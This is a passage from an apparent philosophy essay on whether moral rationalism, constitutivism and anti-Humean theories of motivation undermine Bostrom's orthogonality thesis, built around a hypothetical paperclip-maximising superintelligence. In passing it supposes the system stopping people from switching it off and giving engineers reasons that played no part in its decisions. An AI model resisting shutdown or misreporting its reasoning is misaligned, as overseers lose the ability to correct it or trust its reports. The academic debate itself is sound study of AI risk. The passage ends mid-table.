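Smith asks what Anna's fully rational self would want her to do, given how she actually is. He gives the example of a man who has suffered a humiliating defeat at squash and badly wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. If the man were fully rational, he would calmly walk over and shake hands. But his fully rational self would advise him to leave the court, given his present state.

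Suppose Anna believes that her fully rational self would want her to give, but she has no desire to. Smith regards this mismatch between her belief and her desires as a kind of incoherence, and so as practical irrationality. He therefore thinks that anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational.

The three claims in the puzzle are then consistent. Anna's judgement is a belief, as cognitivism requires, and it is about an objective matter as long as all fully rational agents would want the same thing in her circumstances. If she is rational, she is motivated to act on her judgement, so a conditional form of judgement internalism is true. The Humean theory is also true, because the belief does not motivate her without a desire, and if she were depressed she could have the belief but lack the desire.

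Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, rejects two parts of this solution. He argues that what we have reason to do is not what we would want to do if we were fully rational, and that Smith fails to show that people who believe an act is morally required must be either motivated to do it or practically irrational. If Copp is right about motivation, externalism remains an option, and the paperclip system might be fully rational while ignoring what it knows to be right. His objection about reasons does less to protect the orthogonality thesis, because all fully rational agents might still want the same things even if this did not settle what they had reason to do.

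Strandberg objects that Smith relies on two standards of rationality that can conflict. One requires an agent to have the desires she *would* have if her desires were fully coherent, and the other requires her to have the desires she *believes* she would have. Suppose Anna wrongly believes that she would not want to play music if she were fully rational, and so stops wanting to. Her desires now fit her belief, but they may be further from the ones she would have if her desires were fully coherent. Similarly, a machine that mistakenly concluded that fully rational agents want only paperclips could want only paperclips without a mismatch between its beliefs and its desires.

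### Whether all rational agents would want the same things

Smith's claim that fully rational agents would converge in what they want threatens the orthogonality thesis. If they would all want people to live, no possible agent could be fully rational and care only about paperclips. His claim about motivation does not threaten the thesis, because it allows an agent to judge that killing is wrong and be unmoved if the agent is practically irrational.

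Smith needs convergence because he thinks arbitrary desires cannot justify anything. Strandberg quotes his claim that "arbitrariness, as such, always undermines normativity" from *In Defence of The Moral Problem* (2009), a reply to Copp and two other critics that first appeared in 1997. Smith had illustrated the point in the symposium with his colleagues, in answer to Foot's remark about the citizens of Leningrad. They loved their city because they grew up there, and it would have been absurd for them to disapprove of Berliners for loving Berlin. If caring about justice were like this, we could *dislike* selfish people, as we might dislike someone who grins constantly, but we could not say they were making a mistake. Smith thinks we would rightly panic at this thought.

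This may show that we think of morality as something reason requires, but it does not show that reason requires it. Smith accepts this and allows that all moral judgements might be false.

Convergence also has to hold for every possible agent. Smith imagines that everyone who actually exists wants only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement would be luck, because there could have been people who wanted something else. So even if all humans would come to agree about morality, a single *possible* machine that met all of Smith's conditions and wanted only paperclips would refute his claim.

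Smith accepts that people can like different drinks. He prefers beer, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to the bar that sells good wine. Sobel points out that this works only for preferences that people treat as matters of taste. He borrows a contrast from Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, while he opposes cruelty and wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. For Smith to be right, rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are mere tastes and share all the others. The paperclip system's preference is more like opposition to cruelty, because the system wants its future self to make paperclips even if that self has lost interest in them.

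Smith's main evidence for convergence is that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Sobel replies that much of this agreement had other causes, such as force, religious authority, or a shared moral education. Smith needs cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of facts and good reasoning. Even then, the agreement would be among human beings, who have much more in common with one another than with every possible agent.

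Sobel also objects to Smith's claim that without convergence there would be no normative reasons at all. Sobel finds it hard to take seriously that a man would then have no reason to avoid pain, or to choose a flavour of ice cream he likes over one he finds disgusting.

Convergence would be easy to guarantee if "rational" already implied having certain desires. As Hubin notes in *Converging on Values* (1999), if it is irrational not to want less suffering, then all rational agents will want less suffering. But the paperclip system would then be irrational by definition, and we would learn nothing about what it would do. Smith's conditions for rationality do not mention any particular desire, and the system seems to meet them. It could have true beliefs and reason very well about means, and because it has only one final goal, its desires could hardly be more unified.

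Smith now accepts that his 1994 argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's arguments and revise their own beliefs and desires until these fit together. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, so their desires differ. To say which of them started from bad premises, we would already need to know which desires fully rational agents would share. In the 1994 book, Smith had said that people who reason from bad premises are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now thinks he failed to explain what these are without assuming the answer. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* finds his reply to Harman's example of a successful criminal inadequate for a similar reason. Smith's condition requires unanimity, so it would fail if even one fully rational criminal did not want to reform.

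Smith has since tried to derive convergence from the nature of agency instead. If convergence fails altogether, his analysis leads to error theory, and the paperclip system has no moral truths to discover. If convergence is true, defenders of the orthogonality thesis need to explain how a superintelligence could be less than fully rational.

### Intelligence without full rationality

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, not rationality. He allows that there may be objective moral facts that any fully rational agent would understand, and that fully understanding them may necessarily motivate an agent to act on them. Even then, his thesis could be true, because an agent might be excellent at prediction and planning but lack another ability that full rationality requires.

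His example is Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit stipulates that this indifference is "a bare fact" about the man, and that when Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone else would.

This change of attitude could cost him money. On Monday, he would pay £10 to replace a mild ache on Wednesday with agony on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he would pay another £10 to switch back, leaving him with the original ache and £20 less. A good planner would foresee this and either refuse the first exchange or make it impossible to reverse. So the man can plan well, but he has to allow for changes in his preferences. The paperclip system doesn't have this problem, because its preference for paperclips is equally strong every day.

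Parfit uses the example to argue against theories on which our reasons depend on what we want. These theories seem to imply that the man has good reason to choose agony on Tuesday, which Parfit finds absurd. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) accepts this implication. Street calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics", and counts Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula among them. She thinks they are making no mistake if their attitudes fit together and they have made no factual errors. She argues that this seems less absurd when we imagine them in detail, since they would have to be very different from anyone we know.

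The orthogonality thesis can be true whether Parfit or Street is right. If Street is right, the paperclip system could be fully rational, and Smith's convergence claim would be false. If Parfit is right, the system is probably irrational, but may be no worse at making paperclips.

Bostrom's defence would fail if the irrationality made the system a worse planner, as some kinds do. Depression, for example, can make people worse at pursuing almost any aim. Smith's 1989 paper compares two possible principles of reason. The means-ends principle says that if an end is desirable, so are the means to it. The principle of limited altruism says that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable. Smith holds that if both principles are valid, an agent who fails to want what either one recommends violates a norm of reason. But a system that ignored the means-ends principle would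 make very few paperclips, whereas one that ignored limited altruism could make as many as ever.

### Whether an intelligent machine would question its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that Bostrom's way of understanding intelligence undermines the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction. The argument's premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They think the first premise requires *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. They accept the orthogonality thesis only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of achieving a given goal. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

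They point out that a program can be superb at chess and still harmless because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could play better with more computing power, or that it would lose if someone switched it off. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They think a machine that can take such a wide view of its situation should also be able to ask whether winning at chess is worthwhile. They find it arbitrary to assume that its thinking would stop just before this question.

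This is a good reason to expect that a superintelligence *could* question its final goal, but not that it would adopt a new one. The general gives up a battle because she wants to win the war, so her more basic goal has not changed. Müller and Cannon also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess, but even before the game started he probably wanted the child to have fun. People can criticise one of their final goals from the point of view of their others, but the paperclip system has no other final goals from which to criticise its own.

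Häggström replies by considering four possibilities that Müller and Cannon list: a superintelligence might be unable to reflect on its goals, might be able to but not do so, might reflect without revising them, or might revise them without acting on the new ones. He rules out inability, because a superintelligence by definition can think about anything that people can. He also rules out revising a goal without acting on it, because an AI's "goal" means whatever the AI acts to achieve.

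Häggström is less certain about how often a superintelligence would reflect on its *final* goal. He suspects that the answer may depend on the machine's design. People seem to do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do it even more, though he describes this as wild extrapolation. If it did reflect, he expects it would usually keep its goal, because it would judge any alternative by how many paperclips would result.

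This prediction makes the partly circular assumption that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of that kind. If Häggström's "Moral Realism Tall Order" holds, the assumption is false. But Müller and Cannon face a similar difficulty, because they must explain what standard the machine would use to reject its goal. They expect a generally intelligent machine to think, among other things, that some goals are better than others. The paperclip system can agree, if "better" means "leading to more paperclips". To reach a different conclusion, it would need a standard that did not depend on what it already wanted. Convergence would have provided one, but Smith's argument for it failed.

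An intelligent agent may have good reasons to change its final goals. In Bostrom's example, an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal, and lets others verify this, so that they will trust it enough to make deals. An agent might also delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is worth. In both cases the agent changes its goals because doing so serves the goals it already has, so neither case is a reason to expect that reflection would make it moral.

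Häggström suggests that people's willingness to change their goals may come from confusion about what they want, and need not be a sign of greater intelligence. He compares the paperclip system's dedication to that of a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. The comparison is imperfect because many addicts wish they did not want the drug, which gives them a reason to change that the paperclip system lacks.

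Müller and Cannon also consider the reply that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation. They ask whether this is possible, and whether a superintelligence *without motivation* would be dangerous. But the paperclip system is strongly motivated to make paperclips. Müller and Cannon add that anyone who gives this reply no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. But a superintelligence that knows what is right and pursues something else is an example of what is possible under the thesis.

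### Whether moral learning and general learning go together

Railton hypothesizes in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) that ethical learning and general learning depend on each other, which gives a different reason to doubt that intelligence and goals can vary independently. If he is right, Bostrom's distinction between intelligence and the rest of rationality might be clear in theory but hard to maintain in a machine that learns. For example, a machine that negotiates has to predict when people will feel cheated, and learning to do so might also teach it which offers are unfair.

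But a machine can recognise that an offer is unfair without caring that it is. The hypothesis would be a greater threat to the orthogonality thesis if machines could learn to predict and plan well only if they also came to *care* about fairness. The evidence from psychopaths that Railton cites does little to support this, because psychopathy is only weakly linked to less developed moral reasoning. In any case, machines might learn differently from humans.

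### How the three forms of the thesis fare

Rationalist internalism is compatible with the possibility form of the orthogonality thesis. Refuting that form would require showing that all fully rational agents would have moral desires and that every superintelligence must be fully rational. Smith has given up his 1994 argument for convergence, and nothing in his account implies that a superb planner must be fully rational in his sense. Railton's hypothesis does not refute this form either, unless every possible way of becoming superintelligent involves learning to care about what is right.

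The no-extra-difficulty form is more vulnerable. Suppose convergence is true, and the reasoning a machine needs for science also tends to give it the desires it would have if it were fully rational. People who wanted to build a paperclip-maker would have to prevent this, perhaps by stopping the machine from thinking about its own goal. Yudkowsky says that this kind of extra difficulty would make his strong form false. Railton's hypothesis could cause the same problem even without convergence, if the best ways of training a machine to reason also made it care about people. There is little evidence for either possibility, but Bostrom's distinction does not rule them out, because he claims only that most combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible.

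The likelihood form would be false if becoming more intelligent usually led real machines to adopt moral goals. Bostrom thinks we may be able to predict a machine's goals from what its designers intend, or from the motives of a particular person if the machine is a copy of that person's brain. These predictions depend on the machine's origin, not its intelligence, so they are compatible with the likelihood form. Smith's evidence that moral argument leads to agreement would count against the likelihood form if the same thing happened among machines, but he was describing people, who share many desires before they start to argue.

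## Constitutivism: moral norms built into agency

When Smith gave up his 1994 argument that all fully rational agents would want the same things, he looked for a better one in the nature of agency. Philosophers call this strategy constitutivism. Constitutivists hold that some aim or norm is part of being an agent, so it applies to anyone who acts.

Constitutivists usually explain their view by comparing action with a game. Someone who pushes the pieces around with no thought of checkmate is not playing chess. The aim of checkmating the opponent is part of the game, and it determines which moves are good. Constitutivists think that action has such an aim too. According to *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009), they must show both that moral norms follow from the features that make something an agent and that agency is not optional in the way that chess is.

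Constitutivism is attractive because it promises to end a regress. As Silverstein (2015) explains in *The Shmagency Question*, we can ask why we should follow any given norm, and the answer usually appeals to another norm, which we can question in the same way. But if a norm is part of acting, it makes no sense to ask whether we should follow it when we act.

Constitutivism threatens the orthogonality thesis more directly than most of the other positions do. On many of them, the paperclip system can avoid the demands of morality by making no moral judgements. Constitutivism bases those demands on agency. Bostrom's thesis is about agents, and a machine that plans and builds factories looks like one. If every agent must care about people, no agent can care only about paperclips, whatever it knows or says about morality.

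How serious the threat is depends on what it means for a norm to be part of agency. If it means that agents always obey the norm, then no agent ever acts wrongly, which is plainly false. Ferrero notes that critics press a worry of this kind. On his own more moderate outline, a *systematic* failure to be guided by the norm amounts to a loss of agency. An occasional liar could then be an agent, but the paperclip system, which never gives weight to people's lives, could not. On a still weaker reading, the norm applies to all agents but they remain free to ignore it. The paperclip system would then still be an agent, though a bad one, and the orthogonality thesis would be safe.

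### Aims that leave almost every goal open

Some norms do seem to be part of acting. If a machine's beliefs about how to get more paperclips never affected what it did, we would have no reason to say that it wanted paperclips. An agent also needs some coherence. A machine that built a factory every morning and dismantled it every afternoon, for no further purpose, would hardly be pursuing paperclips either.

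Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept these norms, because an agent that violated them would be bad at getting what it wanted. The norms rule out very few goals, and the paperclip system would probably satisfy them better than people do.

The philosopher David Velleman proposes that action has a richer aim, intelligibility. Roughly, he thinks agents try to do what makes sense to them given how they understand themselves. But a machine with a single goal should find itself very easy to understand, so pursuing this aim need not lead to a recognisably moral life.

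An argument against the thesis therefore has to derive concern for others from something minimal enough to be true of every agent. Many philosophers doubt this is possible. Baiasu (2016), in *Constitutivism and Transcendental Practical Philosophy*, quotes Eric Wiland's remark that people who claim to get reasons out of agency remind us of conjurors who pull rabbits out of hats.

### Gewirth's argument from freedom to rights

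Alan Gewirth gave one of the most detailed arguments of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He addresses anyone who acts voluntarily for a purpose and can reason about it, and tries to show that such an agent must accept a moral principle or contradict itself. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, gives an outline, which in a slightly simplified form is:

1. I do something voluntarily, for some purpose.
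2. I regard this purpose as good, in whatever sense of "good" I use.
3. I need freedom and well-being in order to act for any purpose at all.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them.
6. Other agents can claim the same right on the same grounds, so every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth concludes that we must act in accordance with the rights of those our actions affect as well as our own. He calls this the principle of generic consistency. The freedom it protects includes the long-term ability to control one's own behaviour, which a person loses when enslaved or imprisoned.

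The paperclip system can accept the first four steps. It makes paperclips on purpose, counts more of them as better, and needs to stay switched on and in control of its factories. Kornai observes that freedom and well-being are among the intermediate goals that Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro expect almost any advanced AI to have.

Morality enters at the fifth step, because to claim a right is to say that other people *ought* not to interfere. The system wants us not to switch it off, and will stop us if it can, but it need not think we would be wrong to do so. A chess player may need her queen to win, yet she doesn't think that her opponent ought not to take it. If the system claims only that it *needs* its freedom, then to be consistent it must admit only that people need theirs, which it already knows.

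Gewirth anticipates opponents who deny that rights exist and others who claim rights only for themselves. His full argument takes 380 pages, and philosophers disagree about whether it succeeds. Kornai quotes one who finds it close to watertight and another, Kai Nielsen, who says it "just has to be wrong" and that the task is to find out where.

### Kornai's proposal for AI, and Armstrong's answer

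Kornai proposes to use Gewirth's argument to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. He wants morality to bind machines in the way mathematics does. We know that no AI, however powerful, will square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its goals. If researchers could turn Gewirth's argument into a computer-checked proof, he thinks, it would apply to every AGI that could follow it, regardless of what that AGI was trying to maximize. For these machines, he writes, the argument would "actually trump the Orthogonality Thesis".

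But the theorem about circles shows that nobody can perform a certain construction, while Gewirth's argument, if sound, shows only that nobody can *deny* the rights of others without contradiction. People can still violate those rights, and they do so every day. Kornai concedes that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild" and that we see agents living with it all the time. The paperclip system would have a practical reason to remove contradictions that spoiled its predictions, but it could remove this one without changing its plans, by no longer claiming any rights for itself.

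Kornai himself raises other difficulties. An AGI might respect the rights of agents but not recognise people as agents, just as people have declared their enemies subhuman. It might be a loose coalition of systems, with no single "I" to start the argument from, or it might refuse to be rational. Kornai takes the last worry from Robert Nozick, who pointed out that a philosopher can offer only rational reasons for being rational.

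Kornai answers that more advanced AGIs would restrain the others. To support this, he hopes for a second theorem showing that no system of logic can prove more than its rivals unless it also proves Gewirth's principle. An AGI that rejected the principle would then reason less well than one that accepted it. This would be a problem for the no-extra-difficulty form of the orthogonality thesis, because it would connect moral conclusions with reasoning power. But Kornai calls these ideas speculative, and a machine that could prove the principle might still not act on it.

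Armstrong mentions Kornai's paper as an example of the "surprisingly common" view that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. He uses ideas of intelligence and goals that are too minimal to raise questions about rights, rather than trying to find a faulty step in Gewirth's argument. For him, intelligence is efficiency in achieving goals, and a system has a goal, roughly, if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals.

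Armstrong then describes how people might build a superintelligence with almost any goal. Suppose they had an "Oracle", a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. They could connect it to a human-level AI whose goal was to make paperclips. This AI would ask the Oracle what each available action would lead to, and choose the one that led to the most paperclips. The combination would be a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who denies that such an agent could exist seems to have to say that nobody could build an Oracle, or that it would fail when used this way.

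A follower of Gewirth can reply that the combined system is an agent and so is committed to respecting our rights. Armstrong could accept this, because the system's commitments do not determine which action it selects. A strict constitutivist might instead object that not even an AI of human-level intelligence could want only paperclips. Against this, Armstrong points to the range of human motives, including those of serial killers and of people who enjoyed watching torture. If such people are agents, agency does not require much concern for others.

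### Korsgaard's argument from reflection to humanity

Christine Korsgaard thinks that action is self-constitution: in choosing what to do, an agent makes itself into a unified being that can be the author of its movements. Her argument for morality in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) begins with the human ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. Baiasu discusses the argument in detail. Its main steps are:

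1. Because we can question our desires, we need reasons to act on them.
2. We get these reasons from our "practical identities", such as being a friend or belonging to a family.
3. We can question any particular identity. A Capulet who falls in love with a Montague may decide that being a Capulet doesn't matter after all.
4. But we need some practical identity or other, or we would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.
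5. This need comes from our humanity, in the sense of our being reflective animals who need reasons.
6. So we must value our humanity if we are to treat any of our identities as a source of reasons, and to value it is to have a moral identity.

The argument seems to move too quickly from needing something to valuing it. Baiasu reports the criticism that Korsgaard assumes whatever makes a thing's value possible must be valuable too. Fire engines would be of little use without fires, but that does not make fires valuable. The paperclip system could likewise value its ability to reflect only as a means to more paperclips, and would then give it up if a simpler mechanism made more.

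The argument needs a further step to get from valuing one's *own* humanity to valuing other people's. Korsgaard argues that reasons are essentially public, so my reasons must count for you as well. But the paperclip system could understand that a woman has a reason to stay alive, and use this to predict that she will run away, without treating that reason as its own.

Smith has a different objection. He takes Korsgaard to think that our reasons come from what we essentially are. He argues that if we are essentially biological organisms, the demand to reproduce would also give us reasons, which could conflict with our reasons to help one another. Baiasu replies that, on Korsgaard's view, our ability to reflect lets us ask whether to accept any such demand. He adds that someone can have this ability without valuing it and still be an agent. This may answer Smith, but it also makes Korsgaard's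 argument a much weaker challenge to the orthogonality thesis. On this reading, the paperclip system could be an agent that has never acquired a moral identity. Baiasu concludes that Korsgaard's argument needs more work.

### Smith's argument from ideal agency

In his 2024 paper, Smith rejects his 1994 account of what makes intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake) open to criticism. He now starts from the metaphysics of agency, without any moral assumptions, instead of relying on moral argument to make people's desires converge.

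He borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea that some kinds of thing come with their own standard. A parasite lives off a host, so we can rank parasites by how successfully they do this. An agent has desires and forms beliefs about how to satisfy them, so we can rank agents too. Kangaroos, magpies and great white sharks are all agents in this sense, though they are too simple to have reasons that could justify what they do. Leaving out some details, his argument runs:

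1. An ideal agent does what it has most reason to do, and does so *robustly*, meaning that it would still do so if circumstances were different.
2. On a Humean view, an agent's reasons depend only on what it would want if its desires were coherent and it knew how to satisfy them.
3. An ideal agent of this Humean kind is fragile. What it wants now may lead it to frustrate its future self, and other agents may get in its way.
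4. Agents would be more robust if they all had two strong desires. One is that everyone should have the ability to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of this ability, unless that use would itself interfere with others.
5. A theory on which ideal agents have these desires is therefore better than the Humean one, as long as it is no more extravagant in other ways.
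6. So every ideal agent wants to help and not to interfere, and all agents capable of having reasons have a reason to do the same.

Apart from this, Smith thinks agents can want anything. An ideal agent could love paperclips and spend most of its time making them, but it could not have paperclips as its *only* final goal.

The fourth step is the hardest to justify from facts about agency alone. The paperclip system has little reason to fear conflict with its future self, because it wants the same thing at all times. It does have to worry about other agents, but our desire not to interfere with it would protect it from us, rather than its own desire not to interfere with us. A burglar is safer if everyone else respects property, but that gives him no reason to respect it himself. Smith addresses this by proposing that ideal agents live in a world where all the other agents are ideal too. But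 even if an agent would be more secure in such a community, it doesn't follow that the agent is defective if it lacks the desires that hold the community together.

Smith considers an agent that succeeds by dominating everyone else. He objects that its success is fragile, because it would fail in nearby possible situations where it was not the most powerful. Making itself stronger would not fully answer the objection, since it would still be weak in some possible situations. But it is not clear why an agent that is in fact secure should care about this, or why caring about it should be part of agency. Smith says he has shown only that his conception of an ideal agent is better than the Humean one, and leaves for later the argument that it is the best.

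Smith also considers the worry, which he links to a 2016 critique by Michael Bukoski, that the argument leaves the content and weight of these reasons very vague. He replies that people can make them more definite by agreeing on social rules, and that philosophers can help by reasoning further, provided they start from the argument's conclusions and not from the moral beliefs they feel surest of. This may be enough for human ethics, but to know whether an ideal machine would spare people, we would need to know whether its desire not to interfere is stronger than its desire for paperclips.

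Even if every step of Smith's argument succeeds, his conclusion is about what *ideal* agents want. Sharks are agents, but they don't want to help anyone. The paperclip system could therefore be a non-ideal agent that has a decisive reason to leave people alone but never acts on it.

Smith's theory might still cause trouble for the system in one way. He thinks ideal agents have self-control, the ability to get themselves to do what they believe they have most reason to do. For example, someone might pinch himself whenever he noticed he was about to act irrationally. If a superintelligence needed this ability to carry out long plans, and also came to believe Smith's conclusion, it might make itself spare us. But it could probably carry out its plans with a narrower ability that kept it working towards paperclips whatever it believed about its reasons.

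### Enoch's shmagent

In a 2006 objection to constitutivism, David Enoch grants that certain aims are part of agency and asks why anyone should care. He imagines a being that replies, in words Ferrero quotes, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever aim constitutivists say agents must have. It performs "shmactions" instead of actions and loses nothing it cares about.

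Silverstein imagines someone playing chess in a building that is about to collapse. Her best chess move may be to advance her rook, but she should leave the building. The aim of chess gives her reasons only if she has a reason to play. Enoch argues that the aim of agency similarly gives us reasons only if we have a reason to be agents, and that this reason cannot come from agency itself.

The main reply is that nobody can raise this question from outside agency. Ferrero points out that every other activity, including chess, is a way of exercising agency. We can stop playing chess while we consider whether it is worth playing, but weighing reasons for and against agency is itself an exercise of agency. So a shmagent that claims not to care about agency is already exercising it when it sincerely asks for a reason to be an agent.

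Silverstein agrees that agency differs from chess, but denies that it is inescapable, because people escape it whenever they fall asleep. They may have to act to escape it, by taking a pill for instance, but he can leave his office even though he has to do something in it to get out. If an agent asks whether to go on being one, the question makes sense, and the agent can answer it by appealing to the norms of agency. Sometimes the answer is no, as when a soldier should throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. If a being that is *not* an agent asks, it is not engaged in practical reasoning, and Silverstein argues that questions about reasons make sense only from an agent's point of view.

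### Whether the paperclip system is a shmagent

This reply may be enough to defend constitutivism as a theory of where reasons come from. It does less to show that a superintelligence would be moral, because the paperclip system need not ask anyone for a reason. Ferrero accepts that some beings could be utterly indifferent to agency. He says this possibility does not matter to the debate about the source of norms, and he may be right. But it matters a great deal to the orthogonality thesis, which is about what kinds of beings could exist.

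Ferrero uses "agency" to mean the ability to guide one's conduct by what one sees as reasons, and to ask others for their reasons and give one's own. The paperclip system may lack this ability. It predicts the results of its possible actions and takes the one that would lead to the most paperclips. If engineers ask it to justify its plans, it can give whatever reasons are most likely to satisfy them, even if those reasons played no part in its decisions. It could be a shmagent and still run its factories well.

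Constitutivists could reply with a thinner account of agency, on which anything that plans is an agent, including the paperclip system. But the norms that clearly apply to every planner only require it to be coherent and to take the means to its ends, so the system could follow them and keep its goal. To refute the possibility form of the thesis, constitutivists would have to show both that no machine could plan at a superhuman level without being an agent in the richer sense and that being such an agent involves having moral aims.

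The first of these claims is somewhat plausible. A superintelligence would have to choose between projects, revise its plans and coordinate many copies of itself, so it might need something like the unity Korsgaard describes. But it could unify itself around making paperclips, just as a person can organise her whole life around winning at chess.

A constitutivist might still reserve the word "agent" for beings with moral aims. Bostrom's claim that agents could have almost any goal would then be wrong as worded. He could restate it as a claim about possible planners, and he already allows that a superintelligence might have nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires. Calling a paperclip maker a planner rather than an agent would give people no less reason to fear it.

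## Anti-Humeanism: beliefs that motivate without desire

Anti-Humeans look for the source of moral motivation in moral beliefs rather than, as constitutivists do, in the nature of agency. They solve Smith's puzzle by rejecting the Humean theory of motivation. On their view, Anna's belief that she ought to give money to famine relief can move her to give, even if she had no earlier desire that giving would satisfy.

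The Humean theory offers the simplest defence of the orthogonality thesis. If no belief can motivate without a separate desire, the paperclip system could learn everything about morality and still want only paperclips. Bostrom cites papers by Smith, David Lewis and Neil Sinhababu that defend the theory. If anti-Humeans are right, the thesis needs a different defence.

### How a belief could motivate

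Anti-Humeans disagree about how moral beliefs motivate. Some, such as Jonathan Dancy, think they do so directly, so that believing it is right to keep a promise is enough to move someone, at least a little, towards keeping it. Others, such as Thomas Nagel, think a belief can produce a desire, and the two then motivate together. Suppose a man who is not hungry buys a sandwich because he believes he will be hungry on the train. We can say that he desires to have food later, but this desire may result only from his belief.

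A third possibility is that one mental state is both a belief and a desire. Philosophers call such a state a "besire". A woman with the besire that cruelty is wrong would both believe that cruelty is wrong and be against it, and she could not lose the belief while keeping the desire, or the reverse.

John McDowell holds that a virtuous person is moved to act just by seeing what a situation requires, and that someone who is unmoved does not see it in quite the same way. On this view, the paperclip system's indifference would be a failure of understanding.

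These differences affect what we should say about the paperclip system. If moral beliefs produce desires, the system might have the belief but lack whatever turns it into a desire. If moral judgements are besires, the system can't make one without being motivated by it. But it might instead have a plain belief that contains the same information about which acts are wrong and doesn't motivate it. To rule this out, a besire theorist would have to argue that nobody can represent an act as wrong without being against it.

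Both sides appeal to everyday cases. In one of Lewis's examples, you would love to have a certain job candidate as a colleague, but you vote for another candidate, whom you dislike, because you believe that hiring the better philosopher would be good. Here a belief seems to override a desire. Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others cold, and that you have a cold desire to hire the best candidate.

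The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from Shafer-Landau in which a woman enrols in law school because she wrongly believes that she wants to be a lawyer. Her courses don't interest her, and she drops out after a summer job shows her that she loves carpentry. If she never wanted to be a lawyer, it seems only her belief can have moved her to enrol. A Humean can reply that she did want to be one until she learned what studying law was like, or that she wanted to please her parents. Humeans can nearly always suggest some such desire, so these cases are unlikely to settle the dispute.

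### Direction of fit

Smith's main argument for the Humean theory starts from the point that failing to match the facts is a defect in a belief but not in a desire. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have opposite "directions of fit", an idea that Skelton (1997), in *Three Accounts of Cognitivist Internalism Undermined*, explains using the work of Mark Platts. Smith's argument is roughly:

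1. Anyone who is motivated to act has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world should fit, not one that should fit the world.
3. A state that the world should fit is a desire.

Therefore, motivation always involves a desire. Besires also seem incoherent on this account. If one state were both the belief that there is milk in the fridge and the desire that there be milk there, then finding the fridge empty should remove the state because it is a belief, but leave it in place because it is a desire.

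The main reply, which the Encyclopedia credits to Margaret Little, is that one state can have both directions of fit if each concerns a different proposition. Anna might have a single state that is both a belief that the famine *ought* to end and a desire that it *end*. Learning that people are still starving gives her no reason to give up either. This reply shows that besires are coherent, but not that anyone has them. A Humean can say that Anna has two states that usually occur together, and that exhausted people can keep the belief after losing the desire.

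The third step of Smith's argument also needs an account of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on desire, Smith holds that to desire something is, roughly, to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Dennis Stampe objects that a nervous tennis player may believe that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and for that reason become disposed to serve that way. He does not want to double-fault, so the belief seems to have produced the disposition without producing a desire.

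Even if Smith's argument succeeds, it does little to protect the orthogonality thesis, because it shows only that motivation always involves a desire, not that the desire must come before the belief. A machine that came to believe that killing is wrong might acquire a new desire not to kill, as Nagel's view allows. Philosophers still disagree about whether the Humean theory is true. Skelton argues that Dancy and another anti-Humean, David McNaughton, fail to refute it, whereas Proctor (2010), in *How moral knowledge motivates*, argues that it is false and that there is no good argument for it.

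### Lewis's proof

In *Desire as Belief* (1988), Lewis tried to give a mathematical refutation of one form of anti-Humeanism, the view that a rational agent desires something exactly as much as she is confident that it is good. He used decision theory, which represents a rational agent's beliefs by credences, or degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, and her desires by numbers that measure how much she values each possibility. On the view Lewis opposed, if Anna is 70% confident that a new railway station in her town would be good, the strength of her desire for it is 0.7.

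Lewis gave a simpler version of the proof in 1996, which Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, sets out clearly. Let A be any proposition, and let A° be the proposition that A is good. V(A) is how much the agent desires A, C(A°) is her credence that A is good, and C(A°|A) is her credence that A is good given that A is true. The argument is:

1. Desire as belief: V(A) = C(A°), both before and after the agent learns something new.
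2. Invariance: V(A) stays the same when the agent learns that A is true.
3. When she learns that A is true, her credence that A is good becomes C(A°|A), so by step 1 her desire for A becomes C(A°|A) too.
4. By step 2 her desire has not changed, so C(A°|A) = C(A°).

The last line means that A and A° are independent. Learning that the station will open must not make Anna any more or less confident that its opening is good. This must remain true however her beliefs change, but Lewis shows that it doesn't.

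Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that the station will open and, independently, a 50% chance that its opening would be good. She then has a credence of 1/4 in each of the four possible combinations. A reliable friend tells her that the station will open, or its opening would be good, or both. This rules out the possibility that neither is true, so she now has a credence of 1/3 in each of the other three.

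| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The station opens, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The station opens, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
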